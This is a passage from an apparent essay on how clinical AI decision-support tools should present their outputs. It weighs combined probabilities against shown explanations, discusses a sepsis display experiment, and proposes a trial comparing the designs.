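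But a clinician who sees 45% and then finds the positive dipstick in the notes may still count it twice, unless they know the figure includes it. So even a combined figure needs a list of its inputs, which is itself a small explanation. Calculating the figure would also require knowing how often the tool makes the same mistakes as clinicians, and the figure couldn't include anything the clinician had no way to enter. In the United States, a tool that didn't show the basis for its recommendations might lose its exemption from medical-device regulation.

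Hiding the evidence also removes clinicians' chance to notice a faulty model. Findings so far suggest this loss may be small, since clinicians who could see a biased model highlighting bones hardly benefited. The loss would be greater for explanations that clinicians can check for themselves, such as an arrow on an X-ray.

The sepsis experiment offers some support for simpler displays. Sivaraman and colleagues compared a single recommendation with two displays that they expected to leave physicians more room to think. One listed two or three options to consider, and the other listed up to three options to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time with the single recommendation, 48% with options to consider and 43% with options to avoid. Only the difference between 56% and 43% was significant, and no display was significantly better than having no AI. Poor lists of options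 to avoid steered physicians away from good treatments. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, five had seen the single recommendation. None of these displays gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would have helped.

A trial could compare the designs directly. Clinicians would first record a probability for each patient. They would then see either the tool's output alone, the output with an explanation of how the tool reached it, the output with an explanation taken from a different patient, or a combined probability with a list of its inputs. The tool would be wrong about as often as in practice, and the real explanation would reveal the flaw behind some of its errors. Some outputs would rest on evidence the clinician had already seen, and others on evidence new to them.

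The real explanation would be informing clinicians if it led them to follow right outputs more and wrong ones less, but only persuading them if it increased agreement with both and another patient's explanation worked just as well. The combined probability would probably do best on ordinary cases and worst when the model was faulty. Suppose that, compared with showing the explanation, it prevented 4 errors per 100 ordinary cases but caused 20 more per 100 cases where the model had a visible flaw. Combining would then be the better design if fewer than about one case in six had such a flaw.
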